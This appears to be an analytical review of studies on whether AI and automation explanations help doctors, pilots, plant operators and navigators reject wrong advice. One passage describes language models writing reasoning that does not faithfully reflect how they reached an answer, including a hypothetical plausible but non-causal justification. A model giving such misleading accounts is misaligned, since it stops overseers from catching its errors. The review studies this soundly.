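Professionals can check a wrong answer against their own knowledge. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages cited from the medical literature. After judging whether the passages supported the model's answer, physicians could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

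In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. When the doctors judged that no citation supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one did, they kept their own in only eight of 23, even though they had committed to it before examining the evidence, as the forcing technique requires.

The comparison can't show that citations caused the change. The doctors themselves decided which citations were supportive, and a doctor already inclined to believe the model might judge its evidence more generously. The errors with supportive citations may also have been on harder questions. No group saw the model's answers without citations, so the experiment didn't measure how often doctors accept answers given without reasons.

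Relying on the citations was sensible on average. On questions that three doctors rated, the model was right 93% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. In a minority of cases, though, a real passage appears to support a wrong answer, and a doctor who checks the passage will be wrongly reassured.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared advice with and without detailed reasons. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. One group saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw step-by-step reasoning, and a third saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. A fourth group worked without the model.

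The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 7.2 percentage points ahead of those who saw the plain diagnosis. But when both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors".

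Part of the advantage came from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The step-by-step version still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for the model's errors. But when they kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit.

Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following its first diagnosis 80% of the time when both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. But the cases themselves may account for some of the difference between formats, since each format was wrong on different cases and on only a few of them (four for the step-by-step version and seven for the list's first choice).

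*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) is consistent with the step-by-step result. It showed physicians a model's answer and then its reasoning, and the reasoning did not reduce the harm from misleading answers. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

Comparable military evidence is scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in a target-identification task, where the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst. It suggests that the cadets' training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but it tested the effect of the advice's source, not the effect of giving reasons.

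### When the written reason hides the mistake

In the military experiments, the scripted agents' displays show the mistake that produced the recommendation. If the Recommender adds 10 minutes for a storm instead of 14, its graph shows 10. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents how the system reached its answer, and these explanations are faithful because the experimenters designed them that way.

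A language model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite several studies that found this problem, and others that found only a loose connection between correct reasoning and a correct answer. Companies also often show users a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out parts of it.

Suppose a language model favours the ground vehicle because the mission order mentions it first, but then writes a paragraph about the vehicle's low fuel consumption. Every figure in the paragraph could be correct, so the operator would find no error like a 10 where the map shows 14. The operator would discover that the aerial vehicle is faster only by checking something the paragraph doesn't mention.

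People are poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a second model wrote some of the explanations after the first had answered, so they could not have been a record of how the first model worked. Participants still found 83% of these explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the first model's own reasoning. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers.

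Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision, because an explanation helps if the person can use it to verify the answer. A valid route through a maze proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. This argument holds when the explanation covers everything the decision depends on, but it is weaker for a plan that depends on many facts, where the operator uses the stated reason to decide which fact to check. If RoboLeader's message had named a hazard that was still there but was not the reason for the detour, people could have checked it, found the message correct and accepted the wrong route.

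### When an explanation works as a check

An explanation lets an operator check a recommendation when it makes a specific claim that the operator can quickly compare with independent evidence, and when a mismatch would show that the recommendation is wrong. The highlighted maze route and the short reason in the first convoy experiment both meet these conditions.

An explanation works as persuasion when the reader can judge only whether it sounds right. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not solve the exam problems, so they had little except their own sense of good reasoning to judge the model's reasoning by. Readers of the LSAT arguments were in a similar position. Such readers can find a fluent explanation of a wrong answer as convincing as an explanation of a right one.

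Evidence that the model selects falls somewhere in between. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study could read real passages from the medical literature, but the model had chosen which ones. A planning aid could similarly quote a genuine intelligence report in support of a route and leave out a later report that the road had flooded. The operator would confirm that the quotation was accurate and still approve the wrong route. To catch the error, the operator would need to see all the recent reports about the route, including those the aid did not cite.

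## Simulator studies with pilots, plant operators and navigators

Professionals can check an aid's advice against years of experience, which the students in most of these experiments lacked. But few studies of professionals both included wrong advice and varied how much of the aid's reasoning people saw, so this research gives only partial evidence on whether seeing the reasoning helps professionals reject wrong advice.

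### A flight planner that treated forecasts as certain

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten sketched routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set for turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and saw a suggested route as soon as each case began.

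Every pilot worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software suggested a poor route that passed between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. It did not account for this possibility because it treated the weather forecast as certain. A route further west was safer.

| Third case | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
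|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Layton and colleagues conclude that a system's design can induce 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. That overstates the evidence, because one pilot in ten chose the same route without any suggestion. The difference between one pilot and four could also easily be due to chance (p is about .30 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

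All ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion checked the weather radar, and at least three of the four who accepted the poor route had worked out an alternative in detail. Several pilots plotted the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast near its end and ruled it out for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

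Six of the ten pilots correctly rejected the automatic suggestion. Each pilot received only one wrong suggestion, so the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The pilots who had to ask for suggestions don't provide a comparable rate, because any who allowed light turbulence and rain received the better western route instead.

In another case, the suggestions helped. Four of the ten pilots who only sketched chose to fly south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the ten had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 went north.

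Sketching made pilots think harder about the forecast in the first case. They had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the point where one option passed close to the storm. Six of the ten stayed further away, and some talked about what would happen if the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions, 18 took the computer's closer route, usually after viewing it on a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable, so these pilots did not miss an error, but the difference suggests that building a plan can expose an assumption that people overlook when they inspect a finished one.

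Layton and colleagues varied when suggestions appeared, not how much reasoning the computer showed. Pilots who saw the automatic route learned that it met limits of no turbulence and no rain. That reason was accurate, but it left out the assumption that made the route risky. A fuller explanation would have exposed the problem only if it had included the fact that the calculation did not account for forecast error.

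### Icing aids and changing confidence

Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, and the pilot may have little time to choose a response. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that showed what to do.

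Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. This supports the argument for giving operators information instead of a recommendation, although the students who chose vehicles did slightly better overall with recommendations. The study with pilots measured how well they handled the icing, not how often they rejected the aid's advice, and a status display does not show an aid's reasoning.

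McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a decision aid for icing that was based on a neural network. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a graph of its current confidence.

Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. An accept-or-reject score wouldn't measure this second benefit, because a pilot who follows bad advice and then corrects the mistake has still accepted the advice. Operators in a vehicle mission can't change their first answer.

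*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that pilots who saw the aid's confidence were less prone to automation bias when its advice was wrong. Many of them said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. This was usually the right choice, because low-confidence advice was correct only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice.

The same strategy would have worked badly for the students who saw confidence labels in the vehicle task, where the two figures were 90% and 60%. The following comparison assumes that each aid gives 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence recommendations, with only two options each time, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right option.

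| Illustrative results for 200 recommendations | Icing aid's accuracy (89% and 25%) | Vehicle agent's accuracy (90% and 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions if the operator accepts everything | 114 | 150 |
| Right decisions if the operator rejects all low-confidence advice | 164 | 130 |
| Correct rejection rate with that strategy | 87% | 80% |
| Hit rate with that strategy | 78% | 60% |

The strategy catches at least 80% of the errors in both columns, so it would look successful for either aid if judged only by the correct rejection rate. But with the vehicle agent, it also rejects 60 good plans to stop 40 bad ones.

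Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. When advice is right 60% of the time, an operator with no other information should reject it if following bad advice does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. When advice is right only 25% of the time, the operator should reject it unless rejecting good advice does more than three times as much harm as following bad advice.

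McGuirl and Sarter's results are good evidence that confidence information can help professionals when it separates mostly right advice from mostly wrong advice. They provide little evidence about whether showing an agent's reasoning helps, because a pilot can reject everything marked "low confidence" without knowing why the aid might be wrong.

### Emergency landings and less checking

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) varied how much of an automated planner's reasoning people saw. Twelve commercial pilots worked as ground dispatchers, finding landing sites for six aircraft at a time under time pressure. The planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. The basic display gave the recommendation and facts about the site. A second added the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, and a third also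 gave the planner's reasons.

Pilots opened the weather reports or approach charts behind 62% to 65% of recommendations with the basic display and 28% to 44% with the other two. Showing the reasons made little or no difference beyond the effect of showing the probability. Trust was highest when pilots saw the reasons and lowest with the basic display.

Sadler and colleagues present greater agreement with the planner as a benefit of transparency, but the effect of transparency on agreement was not significant (p > .10). The experiment also could not test whether transparency helps operators catch errors, because every recommendation was the best available by the planner's own measure of risk, and every rejection therefore counted as disuse.

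The drop in checking would matter if the planner were sometimes wrong. As a rough calculation, suppose pilots check wrong recommendations as often as they checked these, and catch an error only if they check. They would then check about 63% of wrong recommendations with the basic display and 37% with the fuller displays. If checks with the basic display caught more than about 58% of the errors they covered, pilots would catch fewer errors with the fuller displays, even if every check caught the error. But this calculation treats opening a report or chart as the only way to check, and pilots could also see storms on the main map.

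In an earlier study of a similar planner, *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) gave 12 commercial pilots six emergencies. In three of them, the best advice depended on information that the pilots had and the planner lacked. In one of these, a passenger needed medical care, but the planner took no account of the passenger's condition or of the medical facilities near each airport. RoboLeader's mistakes in the convoy task similarly came from missing information.

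The pilots saw the possible landing sites in random order, rated the safety of each and ranked them, rather than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Ho and colleagues compared these rankings with the planner's and with experts' rankings. They found that transparency affected trust, but the rankings do not show how often pilots would have rejected a wrong recommendation. Each pilot also saw only two emergencies with each display, so even with a yes-or-no choice, each would have seen about one wrong recommendation per display.

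Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier simulator study showing that rejecting good advice can be dangerous. Many pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and winds, and those who chose a worse site for its longer runway tended to crash fatally. In the vehicle experiments, transparency mainly reduced disuse, and that benefit could save lives in an emergency like this one.

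### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. In the first two, the displays showed the workings of automation attached to individual parts of the plant, including controllers and interlocks (which block an action when conditions make it unsafe). An operator might see, for example, that an interlock was keeping a valve shut.

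In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures itself, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Transparency improved the crews' performance in the first two experiments but not in the third. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that behaves like an agent.

A military planning agent has more in common with the automation in the third experiment than with an interlock. However, the crews supervised automation that acted by itself and gave them no recommendations, so there were no rejections to count. A crew could perform better because it understood the plant sooner, without overruling a bad plan.

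The third experiment used a different type of automation from the others and also showed its information on dedicated agent displays. Crews may find it harder to connect an agent's actions with the state of the plant when the two are on different screens. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also notes that results vary with how closely designers integrate transparency into the main displays. Testing the same procedure automation with separate and combined displays would show whether the layout was responsible.

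In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) are also sceptical of the SAT scale used in much of the military research. They found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single interface. A result for "level 2" in one experiment may therefore not apply to "level 2" in another. They also found the evidence that the scale predicts people's performance "not compelling".

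Their report also discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which involved an automatic flight-control function that the designers had deliberately hidden from the pilots. The accidents strongly support telling operators what automation is doing. But they don't show whether an explanation helps people reject bad advice, because the function acted without recommending anything.

More recent nuclear research has examined automation failures. Slides from SINTEF (2024), a Norwegian research organisation, describe small simulator studies with single operators. In one example, the automation keeps pursuing its own goals without information about a fault elsewhere in the plant. Such experiments could come closer to measuring correct rejections if researchers recorded how often operators stepped in, with and without a display of the automation's reasoning.

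### Ship navigation

Koen van de Merwe, who led the 2022 review, and colleagues studied ship navigation in *The influence of agent transparency and complexity* (2024). *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites this study as one of several with experts that generally support transparency, but also as a reason for care when decisions are urgent.

The study measured situation awareness, workload and task performance, none of which shows by itself whether navigators reject wrong recommendations. A navigator could better understand why a system proposes a turn to starboard and still follow the proposal when it is wrong. To show that transparency helps navigators catch errors, an experiment would have to include unsafe proposals and report how often navigators refused them with each display.

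### Military operators in the field

The 2022 review found no field study of military operators. It accepted research from both operational settings and simulators, but all 17 studies it included were controlled experiments, nine of them on military subjects. Its search ended in January 2021 and excluded technical reports, where armed forces publish many of their trials, so a field study could exist.

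Sadler and colleagues had commercial pilots choose landing sites in a simulator, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* mislabels their experiment "soldier manoeuvring".

In a field study, unlike a scripted experiment, researchers may never learn whether a rejected plan was wrong, because nobody carries it out. They could later give experts all the information available by then, but not the operator's decision, and ask them to judge each rejected plan. The experts would also have to review a sample of the accepted plans in the same way, because a bad plan can succeed by luck.
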